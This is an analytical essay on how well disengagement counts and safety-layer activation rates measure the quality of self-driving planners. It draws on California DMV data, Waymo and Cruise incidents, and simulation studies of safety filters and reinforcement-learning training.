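Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018) analysed how far the cars drove between disengagements and what triggered the disengagements in *Autonomous vehicles’ disengagements*. Their analysis also doesn't settle whether fewer disengagements go with fewer crashes.

Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, came closer. Their data covered 1,116,605 miles from September 2014 to November 2016, with 5,328 disengagements and 42 crashes. Because the DMV had blacked out vehicle identities in some crash reports, they estimated each company's crash rate indirectly. They divided its disengagements by its crashes to get "disengagements per accident", then divided its disengagement rate by that number. For any given number of disengagements per accident, this makes the estimated crash rate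 proportional to the disengagement rate, so part of the link between the two is built in.

Dividing the raw totals in their data by miles avoids the problem. The table shows these rates for the seven companies with the most miles.

| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Crashes | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Crashes per 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 1,060,200 | 464 | 25 | 0.44 | 2.4 |
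| Volkswagen | 14,946 | 260 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Nissan | 5,584 | 135 | 1 | 24 | 18 |
| Cruise | 10,015 | 284 | 14 | 28 | 140 |
| Delphi | 19,751 | 572 | 1 | 29 | 5 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 2,412 | 1,360 | 0 | 564 | 0 |
| Bosch | 1,918 | 2,067 | 0 | 1,078 | 0 |

Companies with fewer disengagements did not consistently have fewer crashes. The two rates rose almost in proportion from Waymo to Cruise, which had 65 times Waymo's disengagement rate and 59 times its crash rate. But Delphi disengaged as often as Cruise and had one crash, when Cruise's crash rate would have given it about 28. Mercedes-Benz and Bosch disengaged 20 to 40 times as often as Cruise and had no crashes, when Cruise's crash rate would have given them about six combined.

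The kind of streets each company tested on probably explains much of this. Every crash in the data happened at low speed near an intersection on a city street, and Cruise was testing in San Francisco. Companies also counted disengagements differently, so the rates in the fifth column don't all measure the same thing.

Comparing one company with itself over time removes some of these differences. Between the first reporting period and the second, Waymo's disengagement rate fell by 76 percent, from 0.80 to 0.19 per 1,000 miles. Its crashes went from 9 in 424,332 miles to 16 in 635,868, so its crash rate rose by 19 percent. With so few crashes, the true change could be from a halving to a tripling, and even a halving would be a much smaller drop than the one in disengagements.

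The pooled disengagement rate also changed far more than the crash rate. Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020), in *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements*, used a later and larger set of the same reports, with 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes in 3,669,472 miles. That is one disengagement every 23 miles, compared with one every 210 in the data of Banerjee and colleagues, and one crash about every 29,600 miles, compared with 26,600. Most of the jump in disengagements probably came from companies that logged every kind of takeover, as Apple did at first.

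### Drivers who prevent the crashes

Safety drivers take over to prevent crashes, so a disengagement may be the reason why a crash is missing from the data. Suppose a planner gets into D dangerous moments per 1,000 miles. The safety driver catches a share c of them and also makes F needless takeovers. A share h of the uncaught moments end in a crash, and other road users cause B crashes that the planner could not have avoided. Then, per 1,000 miles,

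disengagements = cD + F

crashes = h(1 − c)D + B.

A better planner has a lower D, which reduces both disengagements and crashes. A more vigilant driver has a higher c, which increases disengagements and reduces crashes. Suppose two companies have the same planner, with 2 dangerous moments per 1,000 miles, and one in ten uncaught moments ends in a crash. If one company's drivers catch 95 percent of the moments and the other's catch 80 percent, the first has 1.9 necessary takeovers per 1,000 miles and the second has 1.6. The first has 0.01 avoidable crashes per 1,000 miles and the second has 0.04, four times as many. A study of many companies could therefore find a positive link, a negative one or none, depending on whether the companies differ more in their planners or in their drivers.

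In *Exploratory investigation of disengagements and crashes in autonomous vehicles under mixed traffic*, Khattak, Fontaine and Smith sorted events into disengagements with a crash, disengagements without one, and crashes without a disengagement, and modelled what made each more likely. They also fitted a model that allows for unrecorded circumstances, such as a confusing junction, that affect both the disengagement and the crash. Software failures and the behaviour of other road users both raised the likelihood of a disengagement without a crash. The researchers concluded that disengagements are part of how these cars stay safe.

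That is a reasonable conclusion for cars with safety drivers. However, their categories leave out miles without incidents, so the results describe how incidents end but not how often a planner gets into them. A planner that causes ten times as many incidents, all of which the driver resolves, would look very good in such a model.

The takeovers that did precede crashes are weak evidence about the planner. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched collision reports with disengagement reports for 2015 to 2019 and counted 41 disengagements in the crashes. Drivers started 19 of them as a precaution, and 16 were reactions to a reckless road user nearby. None came from a perception, hardware or software fault. Some disengagements in the companies' collision reports were missing from their disengagement reports, so the disengagement reports were incomplete even for events that ended in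 a crash.

A takeover can also contribute to a crash. Banerjee and colleagues describe a Waymo prototype that had decided to yield to a pedestrian but had not stopped. The safety driver took over as a precaution and braked, and a car changing lanes behind the Waymo hit it.

Crash data are also a weak test of the planner, because other people cause most of the crashes. Sinha, Vu and colleagues (2021) found in *A Crash Injury Model Involving Autonomous Vehicle* that the other party was at fault in 229 of 259 crashes reported in California between October 2014 and June 2020. Goodall (2021) reports in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* that another vehicle struck the car from behind in 73 percent of crashes in self-driving mode. Dixit and colleagues list the first 12 crashes, and the self-driving car was standing still in 7 of them. Many of these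 crashes would happen however well the planner drove, so a large fall in D might barely change the total number of crashes.

But a planner can contribute to a crash that is legally someone else's fault. In another case from Banerjee and colleagues, a Waymo car stopped before a right turn, then edged forward to see the traffic better. The driver behind thought it was completing the turn, started moving and hit it. A safety driver would have had no obvious reason to take over before the impact.

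### A required disengagement rate

There is still a reasonable case for a link. When Google simulated its first 69 reported safety takeovers, 13 ended in contact, so some disengagements did prevent crashes. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company uses such simulations to decide whether its cars are ready to operate without a driver. Waymo estimates a collision rate from the simulated contacts and compares it with human benchmarks. It tests cars on closed courses to check that the simulator reproduces their real braking, and it does not consider either simulation or road driving sufficient alone.

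Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) considered a simpler approach in safety case templates that the consultancy Adelard wrote for Dstl, a British defence research laboratory. A company would have to show that its disengagement rate was below a limit proportionate to the human crash rate. They wrote that, on the face of it, this would be feasible, "if not now, then in the near future". The best disengagement rate in California in 2019 was 76 per million miles, and they put the crash rate for cars in the United States at 4.7 per million miles.

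They did not calculate a limit, but their figures allow a rough one. If one disengagement in five would have ended in a collision, as in Google's simulations, 76 disengagements per million miles would mean about 15 collisions, three times the human rate. To match the human rate, a company would need no more than 23.5 disengagements per million miles, or one every 43,000 miles. By the counts in its last report, Zoox would have met that limit in 2025, with one every 60,700 miles, while Waymo would have missed it, with one every 19,200.

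The result depends heavily on the human crash rate used to set the limit. Banerjee and colleagues used one crash per 500,000 miles, which would raise the requirement to 100,000 miles per disengagement. Dixit and colleagues used one crash per 2.07 million miles, which would raise it to 414,000. Their rate comes from police data that cover only state, US and interstate roads.

The share of disengagements that would have ended in a crash matters even more. In Waymo's Phoenix data, which include every deactivation, fewer than one in a thousand led to a simulated contact. With that share, a company could match the same human crash rate with a disengagement every 213 miles. To set a limit on disengagements, a regulator would have to measure the share separately for each company and update it whenever the software or the instructions to drivers changed. A company could also meet the limit by eliminating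 needless takeovers, which would lower its disengagement rate and raise the share without changing the danger.

Bloomfield and colleagues raised similar doubts, including about the effects of roads, drivers and reporting practices. They added that disengagement data probably underrepresent faults in individual sensors, because companies may not report faults that another part of the system compensated for, or undetected faults that caused no crash. They thought a planned testing programme with full access to the logs could solve some of these problems, but that road testing alone was unlikely to prove a car reliable.

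Trends over time offer some further support. *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025) reports that California disengagements fell from 18,344 in 2.89 million miles in 2019 to 8,303 in 5.11 million miles in 2022, a 74 percent drop in the rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that collisions per self-driven mile have also been declining. But the two trends largely describe different companies. Toyota's research institute, Apple and Mercedes-Benz produced 61 percent of the disengagements in the 2025 study, and Waymo produced less than 3 percent. The crashes come mostly from the companies that drive the most, and Waymo and Cruise had 39 of the 42 crashes in the early data.

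Sinha and colleagues point out that a falling disengagement rate can be misleading even within one company. In Google's reports up to 2019, disengagements started by the system became steadily rarer, but those started by drivers did not. The system may have improved, or experienced drivers may have learned where it tended to disengage and taken over just before it did, which would lower the automatic count without any improvement in the software. Sinha and colleagues think both explanations are partly right, and they wanted companies to release camera and sensor data so that others could check.

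### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise's count was excellent, at more than 60,000 miles per disengagement in the second half of 2020. In October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), the Cruise car braked hard, but she ended up under it. After stopping, the car pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month.

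One crash doesn't show that Cruise's cars crashed often, and the first impact was probably hard to avoid. But the system then decided to pull over, and a safety driver would very likely have kept the car where it was. Cruise's test drivers may never have met this situation, in which case their disengagement counts could not have included the fault. A rate of one disengagement every 60,000 miles reflects fairly ordinary trouble and gives little information about a situation that arises once in several million miles.

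Waymo's record suggests that crashes can fall without a matching fall in disengagements. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *California DMV stats reveal autonomous driving safety efforts* reports that the company had the most miles per disengagement in California in 2020 but ranked seventh in 2021. Its disengagement rate showed no improvement between 2023 and 2025 beyond what chance could explain. Over a similar period, its crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. Differences in which miles and crashes the figures include may explain some of that fall, but it is large and did not show up in the disengagement rate.

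The best evidence on Waymo's crashes comes from an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, which found that Waymo had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. It also found 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*.

Human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported, while Waymo has to report even minor ones. To make the comparison fair, the researchers discarded about a quarter of Waymo's crashes, which were duplicates, had happened off public roads or were too minor for anyone to report to the police. The study is independent except for the mileage, which Waymo supplied. Waymo itself estimates a 94 percent reduction in crashes with serious injuries or worse, over more than 220 million miles.

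Understanding AI's review of 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, from August 2025 to March 2026, fits these results. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Fault was mixed or unclear in only four. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they had nearly always stopped in the wrong place or for too long. In October 2025, for example, a routing error sent a car that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101, where it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

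Zoox reported about a third of Waymo's disengagement rate in 2025, but nobody can check whether its cars also crashed less often, because only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a national crash rate.

### Construction zones

Waymo had trouble with construction zones before the DMV barred its cars from California's freeways in November 2026. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, the company paused freeway trips in San Francisco and Los Angeles in May, after similar incidents, to improve how its cars handled these zones. It had evidently resumed the trips by November. After the ban, it stopped driverless freeway trips in all its markets.

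This doesn't contradict Waymo's low injury rate. The US 101 incidents that the DMV cited caused no collisions, so they don't count toward a crash rate. Waymo also offered freeway trips in only five of its 13 operating areas, so its average mostly reflects driving on city streets. A planner can be much safer than human drivers overall and still do something on one type of road that could kill a construction worker.

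Disengagement counts were supposed to reveal this kind of danger before anyone was hurt, but California's reports had ended by then and had never covered driverless commercial trips. If a safety driver had steered away from such a closure during a test, the takeover would have counted the same in the annual total as one caused by a faulty sensor.

### Dangers that nobody caught

A disengagement count includes only the dangers that the driver or the car detected. If a safety driver looks away while the car drifts towards a cyclist and the cyclist swerves to avoid it, nothing goes into the log. If the software misjudges a scene with full confidence, its self-checks raise no alarm. Crash reports include some of these missed events, but only those that end in contact.

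Safety drivers may also notice less as they gain experience. Banerjee and colleagues found that Waymo's drivers took longer to respond to alarms as the miles accumulated, but the correlation was 0.19, so miles explained less than 4 percent of the variation in response time. According to Sinha and colleagues, a 2019 analysis by Favarò and others found no significant effect.

When there is no safety driver, passengers, other motorists and the police are the people most likely to notice a missed event. A CNN analysis in June 2026 found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly ran red lights, drove into oncoming traffic or came within inches of pedestrians. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated incidents and that it was working on some of them. The analysis shows that such events happen, but not how often, because nobody knows what share of them outsiders record.

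News coverage is a poor guide to that share. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares self-driving car incidents in a database built from media reports with California's mandatory collision reports. Agreement between the two was barely better than chance, and only two of the five turning points in the mandatory data appeared in the media data.

A company can estimate how many dangerous moments it missed by having two groups look for them separately, much as ecologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Suppose safety drivers log 20 dangerous moments, and reviewers who search the recordings without seeing those logs find 30, of which 12 are also in the logs. The reviewers found 12 of the drivers' 20, or 60 percent. If they found 60 percent of all the dangerous moments, there were 50 in total, and neither group found 12 of them. This works only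 if the two groups miss events independently. Dangers that both groups find hard to recognise, such as a lane closure with badly placed cones, would make the estimate too low.

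## What does the activation rate of a safety layer say about the planner?

A safety layer applies the same test to every command the planner proposes, so counting its activations avoids some of the problems with counting takeovers by safety drivers, who can get tired or nervous. Activations can also be much more frequent than takeovers, so engineers need less driving to estimate the rate. But the count depends on the test, and engineers build these tests in very different ways.

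### How a layer decides

Some layers enforce a rule envelope, a set of formulas that mark the limits of safe driving. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017. Its central rule is a minimum following distance, long enough for the car to stop in time if the one ahead brakes hard. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, use a simplified version:

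d = v² / 2a − v₀² / 2a₀ + vδ

Here v and a are the car's own speed and braking rate, v₀ and a₀ are those of the car ahead, and δ is the delay before the brakes act. In the cut-in from the opening section, the speeds are 20 and 15 metres per second and the gap is 15 metres. If the engineers assume that both cars brake at 6 metres per second squared and that the delay is half a second, the required distance is 24.6 metres and the layer activates. If they assume 8 metres per second squared and 0.2 seconds, the required distance is 14.9 metres and the layer doesn't activate, even though the planner is the same.

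Other layers check a whole trajectory. The one beneath Vitelli and colleagues' planner replaces a failed trajectory with the closest of the layer's own alternatives that passes. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a more elaborate design, in which the software checks a recovery trajectory before the car starts to follow it and can interrupt the manoeuvre if a hazard appears or the car gets stuck. If no trajectory passes, the software brakes conservatively, and this braking doesn't have to pass the check. An engineer has to decide whether to count a long recovery with one interruption as one activation or two.

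A third method, projection, replaces a forbidden command with the nearest allowed one. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built a guard that works this way. It represents a command as two numbers, one for steering and one for throttle or braking. The second number runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). Each of the guard's five rules limits one of the two numbers. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. If the planner proposes 0.4 for throttle and the obstacle rule allows at most −0.3, the guard executes −0.3 and leaves the steering unchanged.

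Some designs have no activations to count. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes Motional's DriveIRL planner, which usually generates 50 to 150 possible trajectories. A filter discards the unsafe ones before a learned model picks from the rest, so the filter never replaces a choice the planner has made. In Cao and colleagues' design, the car executes (1 − λ) times the planner's command plus λ times a safe one, and the weight λ rises with the risk. An engineer could log the average λ, but any threshold for counting an activation would be arbitrary.

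### Steps, sizes and fallbacks

There are several ways to measure activations, even when they are well defined. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports three measures: the share of steps the filter altered, the average size of the correction, and the share of steps on emergency fallback. The tests covered 12 controllers for adaptive cruise control, which holds a car's speed and its distance to the car ahead. The controllers were frozen, meaning they learned nothing further during the tests.

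Each controller drove in simulation under eight filters, with the same starting positions and traffic each time. There were 2,400 runs per filter, each lasting up to 500 steps of 0.1 seconds. Zhou and colleagues counted a run as safe if the car never collided and always kept a gap of at least 3 metres plus the distance it covers in 1.5 seconds. At steps where the filter could not compute an allowed command, the emergency fallback was maximum braking.

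| Filter | Steps altered | Average correction (commands run from −1 to 1) | Steps on emergency fallback | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0% | 41.7% |
| Barrier rule, one vehicle model | 8.11% | 0.0177 | 0.60% | 74.4% |
| Fixed error margin, eight vehicle models | 6.51% | 0.0172 | 0.91% | 88.9% |
| Updated error margin, up to eight vehicle models | 6.63% | 0.0183 | 0.95% | 94.3% |
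| Barrier rule, eight vehicle models | 8.02% | 0.0179 | 0.73% | 99.0% |

With the same controllers, the eight filters altered between 6.5 and 8.1 percent of steps. The two barrier filters altered almost the same share, but one kept 74.4 percent of runs safe and the other 99.0 percent. The safer filter checked each command against eight assumptions about the car's weight, the slope and the strength of the engine and brakes, while the other checked against only one. So the activation rate didn't show how well a layer protected the car, let alone how well the controllers drove.

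Both barrier filters probably intervened more often because their rule lets the margin shrink by no more than 20 percent per step, so they can act while the car is still well clear of the limit.

The corrections were mostly small. The one-model barrier filter's average correction, counting only the steps it altered, was about 0.22, or roughly 0.7 metres per second squared for a 1,500-kilogram car, which is about as gentle as the braking that resolves the cut-in.

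The share of altered steps also depends on how long the interventions last. Eight percent of a 50-second run is four seconds, which could be one steady brake or forty separate brief corrections. The average correction doesn't show where the corrections happen. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a filter supervising a human driver on a track cut the requested torque by more than 1,200 newton-metres at the entrance to turns, but left the driver largely alone on the straights.

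A count of activations also treats lifting off the throttle and an emergency stop as equal. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) reports them separately. With lane information from the car's learned software, the safety layer could tell that some obstacles were outside the car's lane. Emergency braking became much rarer, and milder throttle releases replaced it. A single total would have hidden most of that improvement, which came from giving the safety layer more information.

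### Catches and false alarms

An activation may be a catch, where the planner's command was unsafe, or a false alarm. Let q be the share of the planner's commands that are unsafe, s the layer's sensitivity (the share of unsafe commands it acts on), and f its false-alarm rate (the share of safe commands it acts on). The activation rate is then

r = sq + f(1 − q).

Suppose two planners each make 100,000 decisions. Planner X proposes 10 unsafe commands and planner Y proposes 2, and the safety layer catches 90 percent of the unsafe commands from each planner.

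| False-alarm rate | Planner X | Planner Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 9 catches + 100 false alarms = 109 | 1.8 catches + 100 false alarms = 102 |
| 0.01 percent | 9 catches + 10 false alarms = 19 | 1.8 catches + 10 false alarms = 12 |

Planner X is five times as dangerous as planner Y, but its activation rate is only 7 percent higher with the first safety layer and only about 60 percent higher with the second, which wrongly acts on one safe command in 10,000. Unsafe commands are so rare that even a very small false-alarm rate produces at least as many false activations as correct ones.

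Random variation in activation counts makes the planners harder to tell apart. At ten decisions per second, 100,000 decisions take less than three hours. By the earlier method for comparing two disengagement rates, detecting the difference between X and Y would take about 90 hours of driving per planner with the first layer and 13 with the second. Both figures are too low, because decisions a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical and activations come in bursts.

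If the engineers know s and f, they can solve for the planner's share of unsafe commands:

q = (r − f) / (s − f).

For planner X and the first layer, this correctly gives 10 in 100,000. But if the engineers had measured the false-alarm rate as 0.11 percent when it was really 0.1, the formula would give a negative number of unsafe commands. They would need to know the rate far more precisely, and it changes from street to street. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues point out that a layer that checks a fixed box in front of the car brakes needlessly for parked cars at the kerb and for oncoming traffic on curves. Their guard checks only the planned path. A box-checking layer would probably activate more often on a street full of parked cars, whatever the planner.

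False alarms can be common. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested three filters on a simulated ball that a planner pushes through a maze containing a movable block. The filters work from a latent, a compressed numerical summary of the camera images and the ball's motion. They calibrated all three filters to let through about 2 percent of unsafe pushes, which gave them nearly the same sensitivity. On recorded pushes, the filters refused 16, 30 and 32 percent of the safe ones.

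In separate runs with the same planner, the filters braked the ball at least once in 57, 79 and 81 percent of the episodes where the goal was reachable. A reference filter that read the exact positions of the ball and the block from the simulator did so in 50 percent. These rates would be far too high for a road car, and a ball in a maze is a crude stand-in for traffic. But because the planner was the same in every run, the experiment isolates the effect of the filter.

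Many of the refusals happened because a filter lacked information. Mootz and colleagues simulated 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same push dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. One filter used the planner's own latent, which had lost the block's position. It refused the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and allowed it in both scenes of the other 116. A filter that cannot distinguish the two scenes has to refuse the safe push in order to block the dangerous one. This filter allowed only 2 percent of all dangerous pushes, but 15 percent of those that were dangerous because of the block.

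Engineers can trade false alarms against missed events by moving the trigger. When Mootz and colleagues set their best filter to miss 0.2 percent of dangerous pushes, it refused 28 percent of the safe ones. When they set it to miss 20 percent, it refused about 4 percent. Uber made a similar trade when it added the one-second pause to its emergency braking. The planner's behaviour is the same at either setting, but the activation count differs severalfold.

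Some activations have nothing to do with the planner or with danger. Zhou and colleagues recorded the cause of every emergency fallback in 180 test runs with the updated error margin. Of 1,241 fallback steps, 808 happened because no command satisfied all the constraints, and the other 433, about a third, happened because the numerical solver that computes the correction failed. None of those 433 steps involved a violation of the required gap.

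Activating the safety layer doesn't always prevent the danger either. In 276 of the 808 steps with no allowed command, the car was already closer than the required gap, even with maximum braking. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that hands control to a fallback when the car can no longer complete its route as planned. In most of the runs that still failed, the fallback had already taken over but could not recover, for example in dense traffic. Those runs would look like successful detections in an activation log.

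### Near-zero collisions with an immature planner

The 2021 SafetyNet experiment is still the clearest demonstration that a safety layer can hide a planner's faults. Vitelli and colleagues ran their learned planner in simulation on 80 hours of recorded urban driving, cut into 25-second scenes, first with the safety layer off and then with it on. The simulated traffic followed its recorded path but could slow down to avoid a collision.

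| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Layer off | Layer on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive behaviour | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

"Collision" here includes coming within 5 centimetres of another road user, an obstacle or the edge of the road, so many of the 91.5 would not have been crashes. A car counts as passive when it is behind the human driver's recorded position and more than 5 metres per second slower than the driver was. The layer removed about 87 collisions per 1,000 miles and added 63 cases of passive behaviour. Vitelli and colleagues considered this a necessary trade-off.

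They also trained versions of the planner on 5, 50, 150 and 300 hours of driving. With the layer off, the versions with less than 50 hours of training were unstable, left the route and sometimes did not move at all. More training reduced the distance between the planned position and the human driver's position four seconds later, from 2.52 metres with 5 hours to 1.18 metres with 300. With the layer on, collisions and the other safety events were close to zero at every amount of training.

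Vitelli and colleagues concluded that a team can safely deploy even an immature planner with this safety layer, which would speed up development. Their evidence supports this in the simulator, although a 95 percent reduction in collisions still leaves 4.6 per 1,000 miles. Collision rates measured with the layer on are also almost useless for judging the planner. If a company published only those rates, readers could hardly tell whether it had replaced a good planner with a poor one.

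Activations can reveal specific faults in the planner. In the simulation, the layer activated mainly because the planner's trajectory left the road, touched the predicted position of another road user, left too small a gap, steered too abruptly or hit a fixed obstacle. When the team reviewed the planner's failures by hand, they found that it cut corners too closely and treated large vehicles as if they were of ordinary size. Near traffic lights it sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic, which the team traced to artificial disturbances they had added to the training data. An engineer can fix each of these faults, but none would be visible in the collision figures with the layer on.

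But many of the activations probably came from trajectories that were rough but safe, because the team usually set the layer's limits on acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) for comfort.

A rough calculation supports this. If the 150-mile test in San Francisco took 10 hours, the layer was active for about 47 minutes, or 7.9 percent of the driving time. At the simulated rate, the planner would have had about 25 collisions and close calls over that distance without the layer. Even if the layer had taken control for 25 seconds each time, that would account for only about 10 of the 47 minutes.

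The layer also missed some dangers. In one simulated case, the planner had driven the car close to the line between the lanes when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback trajectory failed to keep a comfortable distance. Vitelli and colleagues explain that the layer neither limited how close the car could drive to the line nor fully allowed for errors in predicting other drivers.

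### The same layer on the same scenes

If two planners drive the same scenes beneath the same layer, and the layer has the same false-alarm rate for both, the false alarms nearly cancel when an engineer subtracts one rate from the other:

r(X) − r(Y) = (s − f) × (q(X) − q(Y)).

In the example with the 0.1 percent false-alarm rate, the difference is 7.2 activations per 100,000 decisions. Dividing by 0.899 gives 8, the true difference in unsafe commands. The engineer still needs a good estimate of the sensitivity, but a small error in the false-alarm rate no longer ruins the result. The method's weak point is its assumption that both planners have the same false-alarm rate. A planner that drives safely but close to the trigger condition will cause more false alarms than a cautious one.

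The activation rate depends as much on the scenes as on the layer. Without any filter, the 12 controllers that Zhou and colleagues tested kept 50 percent of runs safe when the car ahead braked once, but only 8.3 percent when it kept stopping and starting. On a 3-degree slope, the same controllers kept 52 percent of stop-and-go runs safe. A team that compared one planner's activations in stop-and-go traffic with another's on open roads would mostly be measuring the difference in traffic.

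Patiño Idarraga and colleagues came close to the right experiment. They put their guard beneath TFv6, an existing learned driver, and tested it on 100 pairs of simulated routes with rare hazards. The routes in each pair had the same road and hazard, but in one the objects looked unfamiliar or were arranged in an unfamiliar way. With the guard, the share of routes the car completed cleanly rose from 70.7 to 81.3 percent on the unfamiliar routes and fell slightly, from 93.3 to 92.3 percent, on the familiar ones. Collisions became less common in every category, and pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3 to 3.0 percent of routes. However, the share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3 to 92.0 percent.

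They interpret the loss on familiar routes as a measure of how often the guard intervenes unnecessarily. That is a reasonable first guess, but the loss reflects how much the needless interventions hurt performance, and a brief or gentle one may not hurt it at all. The loss is also small. One percentage point is about 3 of the 300 runs, and the figures without the guard come from a public leaderboard rather than the team's own runs. They did not publish how often the guard changed a command. If they had, the difference in that rate between the two kinds of route would have been a good measure of how the learned driver handles unfamiliar scenes, since the road and the hazard stay the same.

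A drone experiment in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) shows why outcomes need activations beside them. Adding a safety layer to an already trained controller prevented all the contacts that the researchers had observed without it. Even after training on the full dataset, the layer still corrected about two fifths of the controller's proposals. Judged by contacts alone, the drone flew perfectly. (The researchers also trained a controller with the layer in place, which may change what it proposes.)

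A safety layer can also hide the planner's mistakes from safety drivers. Phan-Minh and colleagues tested DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip with and without its safety filter. Without the filter, the car drove 8.8 miles by itself and the safety driver took over twice for undesired behaviour. With it, the car drove 6.9 miles and the driver took over only where the test rules required it, such as in construction zones. If the filter had made no difference, both takeovers for undesired behaviour would still have fallen in the miles without it about 31 percent of the time, so the evidence is weak. In simulation on 3,000 scenes, the filter cut the collision score from 0.003 to 0.001 and the progress score from 0.986 to 0.971. Any resulting fall in disengagements would come from the filter, with no change in the learned part of the planner.

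### Does any company publish its rate?

No company appears to publish its safety layer's activation rate regularly. The 7.9 percent figure from San Francisco is a rare exception, from a single 2021 test by a self-driving division of Woven Planet, a Toyota company. It is a share of time, so converting it into activations per 1,000 miles requires knowing how long each activation lasted. Vitelli and colleagues did not publish how the activation rate changed as they trained the planner on more data, which would have shown how closely activations track the planner's quality.

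Academic teams publish more activation rates, but mostly from simulation. Waymo's published safety results cover crashes, and California's new reports on hard braking will count the safety layer's hardest braking together with the planner's own.

Companies could probably measure the activation rate easily, because the software can record every activation automatically. They have an understandable reason not to publish it, since a strict safety layer or a difficult city would make a good planner look bad. To interpret the rate, outsiders would need the trigger conditions, the unit of counting and some description of the scenes. Vitelli and colleagues listed the checks in their layer but not the numerical limits for most of them, so their 7.9 percent can't be compared with another company's figure.

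## Does training beneath a safety layer make a planner better, or only less often overridden?

Vitelli and colleagues trained their planner on recorded driving and added the safety layer beneath it afterwards, so the layer could hide the planner's faults but not cause them. Other planners learn by driving, usually in a simulator, and engineers may keep a safety layer active during training to prevent crashes. The layer then influences what the planner learns. If activations become rarer during training, the planner may have learned to avoid danger, or it may have learned only which commands the layer accepts. It may also come to rely on the layer and drive badly without it.

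### What goes into the training record

In reinforcement learning, a program tries commands, receives a number called a reward after each one, and shifts towards the commands that led to higher rewards. A driving planner's reward might rise with progress and fall sharply after a collision. The planner learns from a record of each situation, the command, the reward and the next situation.

A safety layer makes the command in that record ambiguous. Suppose the planner proposes a throttle of 0.4 during the cut-in, and the layer instead executes −0.3, which is moderate braking. The car slows, avoids a collision, and continues the drive. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four ways to record such a step. The last column shows what the planner would tend to learn from each.

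| What the record holds | The cut-in as recorded | Likely lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed command | Throttle 0.4, no collision | Lean on the layer |
| Proposed command and a penalty | Throttle 0.4, no collision, points deducted | Avoid triggering the layer |
| Executed command | Braking 0.3, no collision | Imitate the layer |
| Both commands | One entry for each, with the penalty on the proposal | Avoid the proposal and imitate the replacement |

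A planner can learn to rely on the safety layer even when the learning algorithm works correctly. Suppose braking early for a cut-in scores 8 points. Braking late scores 10, except that one time in twenty it ends in a collision, which scores −100. Without a layer, braking late averages 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 points, so the planner learns to brake early. Now suppose a layer steps in every time the planner brakes late, which prevents the collision but loses half a point for firmer braking. Braking late then scores 9.5, and the planner learns to brake late. A penalty for each activation reverses this only if it is larger than 1.5 points.

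Recording the executed command stops the planner from crediting the throttle with a good result, but it also leaves no record of the throttle. Whether this works may depend on the learning algorithm. On-policy algorithms update the planner from commands it has just chosen, while off-policy algorithms can also learn from commands that came from elsewhere. Krasowski and colleagues expect recording the executed command to work better with off-policy algorithms, because the planner didn't choose that command.

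Some information is lost whichever command is recorded. If the layer replaces throttle commands of 0.4 and 0.9 with the same braking command of −0.3, the outcomes are identical, and Cao and colleagues point out that the planner then has little information about which proposal was worse. A penalty proportional to the size of the correction would distinguish them, because the corrections are 0.7 and 1.2, but a flat penalty would not. Cao and colleagues' blended commands reduce the problem, because the proposal still affects the car during all but the strongest interventions.

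An engineer could also use counterfactual simulation for training, by estimating in a simulator what the refused command would have done and adding that estimate to the record. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes this option but leaves it for future work.

### Snake with the layer switched off

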